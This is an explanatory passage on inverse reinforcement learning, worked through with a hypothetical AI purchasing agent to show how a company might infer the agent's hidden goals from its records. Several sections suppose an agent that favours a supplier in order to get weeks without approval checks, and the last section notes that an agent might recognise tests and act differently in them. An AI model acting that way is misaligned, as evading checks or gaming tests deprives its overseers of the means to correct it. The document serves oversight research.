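In a one-off choice, the model's probability of each action is the reference model's probability times the exponential of β times the reward r, rescaled so that the probabilities add to 1. Solving for r again gives the logarithm of a ratio of policies, with the same kind of state terms. But this r is the whole reward that moved the model away from the reference, including the bonus, so the company has to subtract the bonus to get the residual reward.

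The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. Suppose the reference model already favored B before any bonus existed, perhaps because B's name appeared more often in its training text. The table gives the extra reward for B at β = 1 if the agent buys from B in 60% of weeks under the same bonuses.

| Reference model's share for B | Predicted share for B with the bonus | Extra reward for B |
|---|---|---|
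| 50% | 27% | 1.41 |
| 70% | 46% | 0.56 |
| 80% | 60% | 0.02 |

The top row is the incentive-follower, since having no leanings is the same as having a reference model that picks at random. In the bottom row, the earlier habit and the bonus together explain nearly all of the agent's behavior.

A reference baseline works well for finding out what training changed. It also removes habits unrelated to the content of the options, such as Llama 3.3 70B's tendency to take whichever option came first. But if the reference model already had a goal, this baseline would subtract that goal too. A company worried about goals the agent had before that training should therefore calculate the residual against both the reference model and the incentive-follower, and look closely at anything that appears only against the incentive-follower.

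### Fitting a reward to limited records

With unlimited records, the observer could count how often the agent takes each action in each state and put the shares into the formula. Real records are short, so the estimate is uncertain. If the 100 weeks are independent and all alike, the 95% range for the estimate of 1.405 is about 1.0 to 1.8. With only 20 weeks and the same share for B, it is about 0.5 to 2.3. An agent with many possible states will also visit some of them once or never.

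The usual remedy is to describe actions by a few *features* and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them. One feature could be whether an order went to B, and another whether it arrived within two days. Brian Ziebart and colleagues proposed *maximum-entropy IRL* in 2008 to find the weights. It looks for a policy that produces each feature as often as the agent did. Many policies usually qualify, so it takes the most random of them. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the result as the "most non-committal" reward consistent with the demonstrations.

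As the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains, this requirement leads to an exponential formula like the Boltzmann one, in which the probability of a whole sequence of actions grows exponentially with its total reward. The best weights are then the ones that make the observed behavior most probable. A program finds them by repeating a few steps:

1. Start with a guess at the weights and calculate how the agent would behave.
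2. Count how often each feature would occur, and compare this with the record.
3. Raise the weight of any feature that occurs more often in the record than in the prediction, lower the others, and repeat.

For the purchasing agent, we can fix the bonuses and fit one weight, the extra reward for an order from B. With a weight of 0, the prediction is the baseline policy, so the first correction is proportional to the residual of 33 percentage points. If the program adds the whole difference between the observed and predicted shares of orders from B at each step, the weight goes to 0.33, then 0.59, and settles at 1.405. Chen and colleagues fit the weights of their residual reward with this kind of correction. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same general method to payment fraud, alternately updating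 the reward and the policy.

The calculation in the second step can also go wrong. Snoswell and colleagues found that existing programs only approximated the predicted frequencies, and that calculating them exactly recovered rewards better. Cao and colleagues point out that the standard formula for whole sequences in effect treats V as constant, so many IRL methods implicitly assume that the agent does not look ahead. This is harmless for the purchasing agent, but if an agent gives something up now to gain something later, the method would assign the later action's reward to the earlier one.

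Maximum-entropy IRL also fails in the low-stock weeks if they have their own weight. The agent bought from B in all 45 of those weeks, so every increase in the weight makes the observed purchases slightly more probable, and the weight grows without limit.

*Bayesian IRL*, which Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced in 2007, avoids this. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the method as capturing a distribution over all the rewards that could explain the behavior, instead of choosing one. The observer gives each candidate reward a probability before looking at the record, then multiplies it by the probability that an agent with that reward would have produced the record.

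Suppose B's extras in low-stock weeks are worth 3, 5 or 10 points, all equally likely beforehand. The chance of 45 straight orders from B is 0.3% if they are worth 3 points, 44% if 5, and 99% if 10. After rescaling, the probabilities of the three values are 0.2%, 31% and 69%. The record nearly rules out 3 points but does little to distinguish 5 from 10. An observer who initially thought 5 was ten times as likely as 10 would still think it more than four times as likely.

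Counting doesn't work for an agent whose actions are passages of text, because it hardly ever writes the same passage twice. But the formula needs only the ratio of two probabilities, and *Versatile Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Cumulative Rewards* (2021) notes that a ratio is easier to estimate than a probability. A classifier trained to tell the two agents' actions apart can estimate the ratio, as Uchibe and Doya do with a learner and an expert. If the classifier is trained on equally many purchases from the observed agent and the baseline, it should give odds of 2.23 to 1 that an order from B came from the observed agent. The logarithm of 2.23 is 0.802, the figure for B above. *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF* (2025) also estimates a ratio directly for language models, because errors build up when the two probabilities are estimated separately.

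### Hidden constraints

A large extra reward for B is an odd description of an agent that never buys from A when stock is low, because the agent may be unable to or may have a rule against it. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) presents a method for such cases. The method keeps the known reward and attributes the deviations to constraints the observer doesn't know about, which are states, actions or features the agent must avoid.

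A constraint rules out some of the behavior that the known reward predicts and spreads that behavior's probability over the rest. If the agent never showed the behavior that the constraint rules out, the record becomes more probable. The best constraint therefore rules out as much of the predicted behavior as possible without ruling out anything in the record.

We can apply this to the 100 weeks, treating each as a separate choice. A constraint against ever buying from A would remove 73% of the predicted orders, but the agent bought from A 40 times, so we reject it. A constraint against buying from A when stock is low would remove 33% of the predicted orders, and the agent never bought from A when stock was low. With this constraint, the predicted share for B rises from 27% to 60%, which leaves no residual.

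Without limits, the method would forbid everything the agent had not happened to do. Scobee and Sastry therefore consider only simple constraints, each covering one state, action or feature, and add them with a *greedy* algorithm:

1. Find the simple constraint that removes the most predicted behavior that earlier constraints have not already removed.
2. Measure how much it improves the match between predicted and observed behavior.
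3. If the improvement is above a chosen threshold, keep the constraint and repeat. Otherwise stop.

A greedy algorithm can miss the best combination of constraints, but Scobee and Sastry prove that two constraints chosen this way remove at least 75% as much predicted behavior as the best possible pair. The guarantee weakens as more constraints are added, but it never falls below about 63%.

In a test on a simulated 9-by-9 grid with 100 demonstrations, all the constraints the method found were real. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because an agent heading for the bottom-right corner would rarely make that move. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, its predictions matched the demonstrations closely, but many of the constraints it found were false.

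They also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. They had first fitted a reward to people crossing the same space without the obstacle, so that the constraints would show what had changed. The method correctly placed an obstacle in the middle, but it also marked three empty squares as forbidden.

The method depends on the agent never breaking the constraint. If the purchasing agent had bought from A in just one low-stock week, the method would have rejected the constraint. Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2021), in *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations*, relax this by replacing bans with penalties. They subtract the penalties from the known reward and also call them a residual reward. On a grid like Scobee and Sastry's, their method did better with few demonstrations and about as well with more.

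A penalty of 1.405 points on A predicts the same behavior as a bonus of 1.405 points for B, because a Boltzmann chooser's choice probabilities depend only on the difference between the two rewards. Glazier and colleagues allow only penalties, so their method would describe the purchasing agent as avoiding A even if it were attracted to B.

Constraints and extra rewards predict different behavior. If B's extras are worth 5 points in low-stock weeks, a large enough bonus for A would outweigh them, but no bonus would overcome a ban on buying from A. The 45 weeks of records can't separate these explanations, because an agent with the 5-point preference would have a 44% chance of buying from B every time.

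A constraint is also weaker evidence of a goal. Scobee and Sastry define constraints to include both what is prohibited and what is impossible, such as a car's speed limit and the limited power of its engine. The purchasing agent may avoid A in low-stock weeks because A's order form rejects urgent orders. A company that finds a constraint should check for obstacles like this before it considers the agent's motives.

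### Errors in the assumed incentives

The company calculates the total reward from the agent's behavior, without relying on its beliefs about the incentives it provides, and then subtracts the incentive reward. Overestimating the incentive for an action therefore lowers the residual reward for that action by the same amount, and underestimating it raises the residual by the same amount.

Suppose the agent's score also deducts half a point for late delivery, which the company forgot, and A always delivers late. An order from A then earns 1.5 points, so the agent gives up only half a point by choosing B, and the extra reward for B is 0.905, not 1.405. If the deduction were 1.405 points, the residual reward would be zero and the whole apparent preference for B would come from the company's mistake. More records would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

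An error that adds the same amount to both suppliers does no harm because it cancels when they are compared. An error with the same form as the state terms, w(s) − γ · E[w(s′)], is also harmless because the residual reward can only be determined up to terms of that form.

Mistakes of this kind are more likely when the incentives are instructions in words, because someone has to decide how many points a phrase like "prefer the cheaper supplier where reasonable" is worth. It may also be unclear what counts as an incentive. In Shen and colleagues' news task, many single agents gave up views by building safeguards against misinformation. An observer who treats views as the only incentive would infer an extra reward for accuracy, while one who also counts the developer's training in good conduct might infer almost none.

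The company could avoid having to quantify the incentives by measuring the baseline instead of calculating it, as Scobee and Sastry did by first recording people in the empty space. It could have the agent choose between two suppliers that differ only in their bonuses and use the result as its baseline. If the agent bought from the lower-paying supplier in 35% of weeks, instead of the 27% that the formula predicts, the extra reward for B would be 1.02. But the measured baseline would include any habits the agent has in both settings, and the company would have to be sure that the two suppliers were alike in everything else the agent could see.

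## How many different goals fit the same residual?

Infinitely many goals would fit the agent's behavior even if the company made none of these mistakes, knew the incentives exactly, knew the agent's β and discount factor, and had unlimited records. But the company could work out how many dimensions the set of fitting goals has, and which differences between goals it could never detect from the records.

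### A perfect agent reveals less than a noisy one

If an agent that never makes a mistake buys from B every week, the records show only that B's extras are worth at least 1 point to it. More records don't help, because an agent that values the extras at 1.1 points and one that values them at 1,000 points would both buy from B every week.

Ng and Russell extended this to actions with later consequences. As Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate their theorem, a policy π is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

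(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

R lists the reward for being in each state. P_π is a table of the probabilities of moving between states under the agent's policy, and P_a is the same table for an agent that always takes action a. I is the identity matrix, and (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the long-run value of each state if the agent keeps following its policy. The inequality therefore requires that, in every state, the agent's own action leads to states at least as valuable, on average, as any other action would.

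With 100 states and 5 actions, the agent has four alternatives to its chosen action in each state, which makes 400 inequalities. An inequality rules out some rewards, but the set that remains usually has as many dimensions as before. Researchers call this set the *feasible set*. Ng and Russell's reward of zero always belongs to it, because that reward makes both sides of every inequality 0.

Amin and Singh argue that some of this ambiguity is superficial. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same behavior in every possible environment as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so Amin and Singh count them as one reward in different units. They also don't expect an IRL method to recognize an agent that has no goal. Such an agent may do exactly what an agent with a goal would do, so a method that always recognized it would misjudge some agents that do have goals. They set out to remove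 the ambiguity between rewards that lead to the same behavior in the environment the observer has watched but to different behavior in some other environment.

Units matter more when the company already knows part of the reward. Suppose a perfect agent gets 2 points in total for an order from A and 2.405 for one from B. Doubling both numbers leaves its behavior unchanged. But when the company subtracts the bonuses of 2 for A and 1 for B, the extra reward for B over A is 1.405 with the original numbers and 1.81 with the doubled ones. The subtraction makes sense only if a point of the agent's reward is worth the same as a point of bonus. For a Boltzmann agent with a known β, the company can work out the scale from the records, because doubling the rewards would raise B's share from 60% to 69%.

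*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) allows for mistakes without the Boltzmann formula. It sets a limit on how far an agent's behavior may fall short of the best possible, then keeps every reward under which the behavior stays within that limit. If the company allows the purchasing agent an average loss of 0.2 points a week, the extras could be worth anything from 0.67 to 1.5 points. At 1.5, the 40% of orders that go to A lose half a point each, and at 0.67, the 60% that go to B lose a third of a point each, so the average loss is 0.2 in both cases. Adding records from more agents shrinks the set of possible rewards, but a reward that is the same for every action always stays in it.

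An observer learns more from a Boltzmann agent than from a perfect one, whose choices show only which action it prefers. A Boltzmann agent chooses slightly worse actions more often than much worse ones, so the observer also learns how much it prefers one action to another and can replace the inequalities with equations.

### 500 unknowns and 400 equations

If a state has five actions, their probabilities add up to 1, so knowing four gives the fifth. Each state therefore provides four equations for five unknown rewards. Cao and colleagues use this count to explain why one dimension per state always remains undetermined.

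| Setting | Unknown rewards | Equations | Dimensions left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kind of week, 2 suppliers | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 kinds of week, 2 suppliers | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 100 states, 5 actions | 500 | 400 | 100 |
| 100 states, 50 actions | 5,000 | 4,900 | 100 |

One of the leftover dimensions adds the same amount to every reward. In the first row it is the only one, so the records determine B's advantage, which is 1.405 points. With 100 states, there are 99 more. A language model's state is everything it has read so far in its task, so the number of leftover dimensions would be enormous.

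This happens because the agent chooses between actions, never between states. In a low-stock week it can order from A or B, but it can't exchange that week for a high-stock one. The records therefore show how the actions in a state compare, but not how much of an action's appeal comes from its immediate reward and how much from the state it leads to.

According to Kang, the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved in 2002 that no other ambiguity exists. Two rewards lead to the same Boltzmann policy exactly when they differ by terms like the state terms in the formula for the residual reward:

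Φ(s) − γ · E[Φ(s′)]

Researchers call this kind of change *potential shaping*, and they call Φ, which can be any function of the state, the *potential*. The agent gains the Φ of its current state and loses the discounted Φ of the state it moves to. A week later it gains the Φ of that new state, which exactly offsets the earlier loss after discounting. Over a long run, all the added terms cancel except the Φ of the starting state, which the agent can't influence.

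### Wanting an act and wanting its result

Suppose the approval step works with a delay, so an order from B is always followed by a week without approval checks, and an order from A by a week with them. The discount factor is 0.9, and the agent buys from B 60% of the time in both kinds of week.

The company could conclude that the agent gets an extra 1.405 points from ordering from B. It could equally conclude that the agent gets nothing extra from the order itself, but gets 1.561 points from being in an unchecked week. In that case, ordering from B this week earns the agent 1.561 points next week, which are worth 0.9 × 1.561 = 1.405 now. If the current week is also unchecked, the agent gets the points for it whichever supplier it picks, so they don't affect its choice.

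This is potential shaping with Φ = 1.561 in unchecked weeks and 0 in other weeks. The two goals give the same probabilities every week, so no number of records can tell them apart. But a company would react very differently to an agent that likes a supplier than to one that wants to escape oversight.

A mixture of the two goals also fits. If ordering from B is worth c points to the agent, an unchecked week must be worth (1.405 − c) / 0.9 points. The agent might even dislike ordering from B (c = −1) and still do it because an unchecked week is worth 2.672 points.

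The reward could also come later. If an unchecked week always led to a larger budget the week after, a reward of 1.735 for having the larger budget would fit too, since two weeks of discounting reduce it to 1.405. An agent makes the same choices whether it values something for its own sake or only for what always follows from it.

### Situations that never arise

Potential shaping accounts for all the ambiguity only in states that the agent can reach. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that, in tasks with a fixed number of steps and possibly infinitely many states and actions, the observer can identify the reward up to potential shaping and any changes in situations that have zero probability of occurring.

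A Boltzmann agent takes every available action sooner or later, so with a finite list of states and actions, the situations in question are those it can't bring about. Suppose the purchasing agent has no access to the company's bank account and can't gain access through any of its choices. Its reward for emptying the account could be zero or a million points without changing its orders. If some series of orders could lead to access, a large reward would make the agent favor those orders now.

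More of a perfect agent's policy goes unobserved. Amin and Singh consider an observer who sees only the states that such an agent visits. A reward then fits if some optimal policy for it makes the same choices as the agent in those states, whatever the agent would do elsewhere. If the agent always buys from B, the company never sees a week that follows an order from A, so it has to guess what the agent would do in one.

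In practice, a Boltzmann agent's behavior also leaves parts of its goal undetermined. At β = 1, an agent choosing between two actions takes one that is 20 points worse about once in 500 million choices, so no company has enough records to tell whether the action is 20 points worse or 50.

A company deciding whether to give an agent more authority wants to know what the agent would do in situations that its current job rules out. The company's records from that job don't narrow down what the agent's reward could be in those situations unless the company assumes that the agent cares about the same things there as it does on the job.

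### Four features, 15 subsets

Such an assumption usually takes the form of features, which let an observer carry a reward over from one situation to another. But features bring an ambiguity of their own. Go back to the version with one kind of week, where an order from B is worth 1.405 extra points. The company knows of four ways in which B differs from A, and if each has a weight, the records give a single equation:

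w(speed) + w(approval) + w(vendor) + w(incumbent) = 1.405

One equation in four unknowns leaves a three-dimensional family of weights. If the company only asks which features matter, there are 15 possible answers, one for each nonempty set of the four features, and any of them could explain the whole residual. Some weights may be negative. For example, the agent could value speed at 3 points and the shared vendor at −1.595 points.

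With ten features, there would be 1,023 possible answers, and the company may still have left out the true one.

A fitting program will still return a single answer. If the maximum-entropy method starts with all four weights at 0, it changes them by the same amount at every step, because the four features always occur together. Each weight ends at 0.351, which could be mistaken for evidence that the agent cares equally about all four features.

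If the company records speed as the number of days saved, which is 3 for B, rather than as a yes or no, the same program attributes 1.054 of the 1.405 points to speed and 0.117 to each of the other features. The purchases are the same as before, and the company has changed only how it records delivery times.

The company can find out in advance which weights it will be unable to separate. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that two sets of weights lead to the same behavior when their rewards differ only by potential shaping, ignoring situations that never occur. This condition depends only on the difference between the weights, not on the agent's actual goal. The company could therefore do the calculation with the baseline policy before the agent places an order, and would learn that the purchases can reveal only the sum of the four weights.

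They also prove that the squared error of the estimated weights falls in inverse proportion to the number of records, so doubling the records halves it. This holds only for combinations of weights that the records can identify. They cannot identify the split between speed and approvals, so more records would not reduce the error in that split.

### When the ambiguity does no harm

The company may not need to know which goal is the true one, and Skalse and Abate provide a framework for deciding when it does. A model of behavior, such as Boltzmann choice, assigns a policy to each reward. Rewards with the same policy form a group, and the agent's behavior determines which group its reward belongs to, but not which member of the group it is. That is enough if every reward in the group leads to the same answer to the company's question, such as which of two policies is better.

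Skalse and Abate show that the ambiguity is harmless as long as the observer uses the reward in the environment where they inferred it. This holds for perfect choice, for Boltzmann choice, and for the agent with a bonus for randomness. (For perfect choice, we have to assume that the agent uses all of its equally good actions. Otherwise the zero reward would fit, and it ranks all policies equally.)

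For Boltzmann choice, the reason is that shaping changes every policy's total reward by the same amount, the Φ of the starting state. If the company calculates how many points the agent would lose under a rule against buying from B, it gets the same answer whether it assumes the agent likes ordering from B or likes unchecked weeks.

Skalse and Abate find no such guarantee in a new environment. Suppose the company changes its approval process so that the following week's checks no longer depend on the supplier. The table gives B's share under four goals that fit the old records equally well.

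| Reward for ordering from B | Reward for an unchecked week | B's share before | B's share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.405 | 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 1.006 | 60% | 38% |
| 0 | 1.561 | 60% | 27% |
| −1 | 2.672 | 60% | 12% |

The number in the first column could be anything, so every share between 0 and 100% is possible after the change. Without some assumption about the agent's goal, the company can't learn anything about the new process from records of the old one, however many it has.

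This is consistent with an older result that Cao and colleagues recount. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping preserves the best policies in every environment, using shaping terms that depend on the state the agent actually moves to. We can apply their version to the agent that gets 1.405 points for ordering from B by adding 1.561 points for being in an unchecked week and subtracting 1.405 for moving into one. The resulting goal is odd, but it leads to the same behavior under any approval process.

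Under the old process, moving into an unchecked week and ordering from B always happened together. The 1.405 points for one and the −1.405 for the other canceled, so the odd goal was identical to a simple liking for unchecked weeks. Under the new process, the two events no longer always happen together, so the goals are no longer identical. The wrong prediction comes from treating an act and its result as interchangeable when only the company's current rules link them, not from shaping.

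The link can also be probabilistic. Suppose B delivers on time in 80% of weeks. An agent that gets 1.405 points from every order it places with B behaves exactly like one that gets 1.756 points from every order that B delivers on time, since 80% of 1.756 is 1.405. If B's reliability fell to 50%, the first agent would still buy from B in 60% of weeks and the second in 47%. For this reason, Skalse and Abate let rewards depend on the state that an action leads to. Averaging over the possible results gives a simpler reward, but it is equivalent to the original only for one set of probabilities.

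### Treating one option as neutral

Economists usually remove the ambiguity with an assumption. In Magnac and Thesmar's version, as Kang presents it, the observer must already know the reward of one action in every state, usually because they set it to zero. In John Rust's 1987 study of when to replace bus engines, this action is replacing the engine, and the model includes the cost of a new engine.

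For the company, a neutral action would be one that gives the agent its bonus and no private reward. The company could then recover the rest of the reward in three steps:

1. Compare how often the agent takes each action with how often it takes the neutral one. The logarithm of the ratio, divided by β, is the difference in their long-run values.
2. Find the value of each state. The neutral action's immediate reward is known, so V(s) = bonus − (1/β) · ln π(neutral|s) + γ · E[V(s′)], where s′ is the state that the neutral action leads to. This is one equation per state, and together the equations have exactly one solution because γ is less than 1.
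3. Put these values into the formula for the reward of every other action, and subtract the bonuses.

With 100 states, the assumption supplies the 100 missing equations. Kang calls the assumption a normalization, not a restriction, because it doesn't limit which preferences the model can represent. That holds as long as the environment stays the same, since every group of rewards has a member that satisfies the assumption.

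But if the company takes A as the neutral supplier in the example with delayed checks, it assumes that an order from A carries no private reward in any week, including an unchecked one. The reward for being in an unchecked week must then be zero, so the company attributes all 1.405 points to ordering from B. An agent that wants to escape checks would look like one that likes supplier B, and the company would expect it to keep buying from B 60% of the time under the new approval process, when the correct figure would be 27%. Taking B as the neutral supplier gives the same wrong prediction, because it also rules out a reward for the unchecked week itself.

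Machine learning researchers have made the opposite assumption. In *adversarial IRL*, a method that Fu, Luo and Levine introduced in 2017, rewards can depend on states but not on actions. Kang shows that this identifies the reward up to a constant, provided that the result of each action is certain, the states are sufficiently connected, and training reaches the exact solution. If any of these conditions fails, the ambiguity returns. If the company made this assumption about the residual reward, it would infer a reward of 1.561 for unchecked weeks and none for ordering from B. Economists and machine learning researchers could therefore infer different goals from the same purchases without either making a calculation error.

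The choice of a neutral option also matters when the agent gets a new option. In the version with one kind of week, the agent may like B by 1.405 points and be neutral about A, or it may like B by 0.405 points and dislike A by 1 point. Suppose a supplier C appears, with the same bonus as A and nothing that the agent likes or dislikes. C would get 29% of the orders in the first case and 52% in the second.

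It is hard to say which action is neutral for an AI worker. Doing nothing may not be, because the models that Wang and colleagues tested tended to choose the shorter version of a tedious job, so doing less may be attractive in itself. Refusing a task isn't neutral either for a model whose developer trained it to refuse harmful requests. An agent may also seek or avoid chances to ask a supervisor. And if the company treats the action that earns the highest bonus as neutral, it assumes from the start that the agent has no private reason to do as it is told.

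## Can the agent's goal be separated from its competence and its beliefs?

So far the company has assumed that the purchasing agent's precision, β, is 1. Nothing in the purchase records supports that value, and a company would not normally know β or what the agent believes about its two suppliers.

### Precision and preference trade off

At β = 1, the extras had to be worth 1.405 points, of which 0.405 is B's overall advantage and 1 makes up for its lower bonus. At any other β, the overall advantage is 0.405/β:

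extra reward for B = 0.405/β + 1

| β | Predicted share for B from the bonus alone | Residual | Extra reward for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 12.5 points | 5.055 |
| 0.5 | 38% | 22 points | 1.811 |
| 1 | 27% | 33 points | 1.405 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 59 points | 1.081 |

As β rises, the residual grows and the reward needed to explain it shrinks. A nearly perfect agent that still splits its orders must value the two suppliers almost equally, so the extras do little more than cancel the difference in bonus. A careless agent would split its orders almost evenly under most preferences, so only a strong preference could bring it to 60%. Every row fits the records exactly, so more weeks at the same bonuses would make the 60% estimate more precise but would not favor one row over another.

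In every row, the extras are worth more than 1 point. Noise can push an agent toward an even split but never past it, so noise alone cannot explain why B gets more than half of the orders. If B got only 40%, the extras would be worth 1 − 0.405/β points, and an agent with β = 0.405 and no interest in the extras would also choose B 40% of the time. The company would then have no evidence of a private goal unless it knew β.

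Even the conclusion that the extras are worth more than 1 point depends on β being positive. An agent with a negative β usually picks the option it values less. At β = −0.405, an agent that wants only its bonus buys from B with odds of exp(−0.405 × (1 − 2)), or 1.5 to 1, which is 60% of the time. At β = −0.2, an agent that dislikes B's extras by 1.03 points also buys from B 60% of the time. If β can have either sign, the 60% rate is consistent with any value for the extras except exactly 1 point.

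### How wrong can the observer's model be?

In most uses of IRL, a wrong β does little harm. Skalse and Abate studied how far an agent can depart from the observer's model before the inferred reward becomes misleading. They show that an observer who correctly assumes Boltzmann choice but has the wrong positive β still infers a reward that ranks all policies correctly, because the error multiplies every reward by the same factor. Even the Boltzmann formula can be wrong if the observer wants to know only which policy is best for the agent, as long as the actions the agent takes most often in each state are its best ones.

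This tolerance applies only to the total reward, not to what is left after the company subtracts the bonus. At any positive β, the company can correctly conclude that the agent prefers B overall, but it can't tell whether the extras are worth 5 points or only slightly more than 1.

Skalse and Abate find no such tolerance for errors about the discount factor or about where actions lead. Suppose the bonuses change so that an order from A earns the agent 2 points, while an order from B earns it 3 points now but loses it 2 points a week later. An agent that wants only these points, with β = 1 and a weekly discount factor of 0.5, values either order at 2 points and splits its orders evenly between A and B. A company that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 values an order from B at 1.2 points and expects B to get 31% of orders. From the even split, it would conclude that the agent gets a private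 reward of 0.8 points from B, when the agent is only more short-sighted than the company thinks.

### Every goal fits some planner

The errors above occur within a known kind of formula. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can learn without assuming any formula. They describe an agent as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill, mistakes and biases. A pair fits if p(R) is the agent's policy. They assume that the observer knows the whole policy, so watching the agent for longer would add nothing.

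Their theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner makes the two fit. The proof is short: take the planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed policy. So behavior alone doesn't rule out any goal. They also list three pairs that fit any agent at all:

- The agent has no goal. Its reward is zero everywhere, and its planner always produces the observed policy.
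- The agent wants to do exactly what it does. It gets a reward of 1 for the action it takes in each state and 0 for any other, and its planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The agent wants to avoid what it does. It gets −1 for the action it takes and 0 for any other, and its planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

The one-line program that buys from B with probability 0.6 is an example of an agent with no goal. Every more sensible pairing of a goal with a way of choosing also produces the same behavior when the signs of both are reversed. An agent that likes B and chooses well behaves exactly like one that dislikes B equally and chooses against its preferences.

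It is natural to answer that we should prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann test this idea by measuring the simplicity of a pair as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A program that produces a fitting pair can also produce the policy, by applying the planner to the reward. So no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
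2. Turning the policy into any of the three pairs above takes only a few more lines of code. These pairs are therefore about as simple as a fitting pair can be.
3. A realistic pair has to include details that the policy leaves open, such as how much of each choice is due to bias. It is therefore probably more complicated.

They proved the result about the three pairs, but their claim about realistic pairs is a conjecture, which they support partly by noting how often people disagree about what is rational. The proof also depends on the programming language, because a contrived language could make the true pair the shortest program. They exclude such languages by requiring that a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign, take little code.

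Other measures of simplicity do no better. If we count a program's running time as well as its length, an agent with no goal is still among the simplest explanations. Limiting the complexity of only the reward or only the planner fails because each of the three pairs has a trivial reward or a trivial planner. Requiring the two to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but it would still allow a mixture in which the agent has no goal in some states and wants to do exactly what it does in the others.

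The purchasing example shows the same problem on a small scale. Describing an agent that likes B takes two parameters, β and the value of the extras. Describing the perverse agent, which wants only its bonus, takes one, β = −0.405, and fits equally well. A company that chose the description with fewer parameters would therefore choose the perverse agent.

Although these pairs produce the same policy, the difference between them matters when the company changes the agent's competence. Suppose an upgrade raises β to 5 and leaves the goal unchanged. An agent that values the extras at 1.405 points would then buy from B in 88% of weeks, while the formerly perverse agent would do so in less than 1%.

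Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about the reward or the planner that observation cannot supply. The company made one when it required β to be positive. People make such assumptions whenever they judge what someone else wants. These judgments often agree, and Armstrong and Mindermann take this as a sign that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone.

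### Learning the agent's mistakes

The theorem leaves open how strong the assumptions have to be. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues at Berkeley tried to keep them weak and learn the rest from data. They start with the example of a graduate student who begins a paper a month before it is due, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An observer who attributes this to a taste for immediate rewards might infer that the student enjoys late nights of writing, while one who knows that people underestimate how long work takes would infer that the student wanted to finish on time.

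Shah and colleagues assume that the agent plans in the same way in similar environments. This is not enough by itself, because an agent that minimizes the opposite reward would also plan consistently. They therefore add one of two further assumptions:

- The observer knows the agent's reward in some tasks. A program learns the planner from those tasks, then holds it fixed and searches for the reward in the others.
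- The agent is close to optimal. The program learns the planner and the rewards together, and a penalty keeps the planner near perfect choice.

They tested both on simulated agents that moved around a grid and had biases such as short-sightedness and overconfidence about where a move would lead. Learning the planner could give better rewards than assuming the wrong bias. But the program used a neural network to imitate planning, and the network's errors outweighed the benefit of learning. An exact planning calculation with a slightly wrong model of the agent did better. This is partly a limitation of 2019 neural networks, so it doesn't show that the approach cannot work.

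*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes a method that doesn't need a separate planner. A model trains on examples of behavior paired with the rewards behind it, and learns to predict the rewards directly from the behavior. With enough examples, its predictions approach the best guess possible from the behavior, whatever mistakes the agents make. But this holds only for agents like those in the examples, and someone has to know the rewards those agents had.

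*Human irrationality: both bad and good for reward inference* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) shows that an irrational agent can reveal more about its reward than a perfectly rational one if the observer models the irrationality correctly. When the observer treated systematic errors as random noise, the inference was sometimes worse than making none.

The purchasing agent shows how this can happen. When an order from B led to a week without approval checks, the records could not show whether the agent liked ordering from B or liked unchecked weeks. If the company knew that the agent never looks beyond the current week, the question would be settled. Such an agent can't order from B for the sake of next week, so the whole 1.405 points must come from the order itself. (Its attitude to unchecked weeks would stay unknown, because it would never affect an order.)

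### Calibrating an AI agent

An AI agent should be easier to study in this way than a person, because the company can give test choices to thousands of copies that don't remember one another, and it can set the rewards itself.

In the earlier test, two suppliers differed only in their bonuses, and the agent picked the lower-paying one 35% of the time. Using that result as the baseline makes B's extras worth 1.02 points. This is correct if β is 1 and the agent picked the lower-paying supplier because of a habit, such as taking the first supplier on the list, that has the same effect in the real job. If noise is the only reason, β is ln(0.65/0.35), or 0.62, and the extras are worth 0.405/0.62 + 1, or about 1.65 points. A thousand choices in a second test with a 2-point difference would be enough to tell the two explanations apart, because the agent would pick the lower-paying supplier 22% of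 the time if it is noisy and 17% if it has the habit.

The test works only if the agent cares about the bonus as much, and makes the same mistakes, in the test as in the job. The agent doesn't have to value a bonus point as much as the company expects. If it cares half as much, the estimated β will be half as large, and the value of the extras, measured in bonus points, will still be correct.

The β measured in tests may not hold in the real job. A test asks one short question, while in the real job the choice of supplier may be a small step in a long task with many other demands. Shah and colleagues assume that planning is consistent across tasks, but they consider this a strong assumption even for people, who probably have different biases in different tasks. An agent may also recognize a test and behave differently. If it chose carelessly in tests and the company measured a β of 0.1, the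 baseline would be 47.5% and the residual only 12.5 points, which the company might dismiss.

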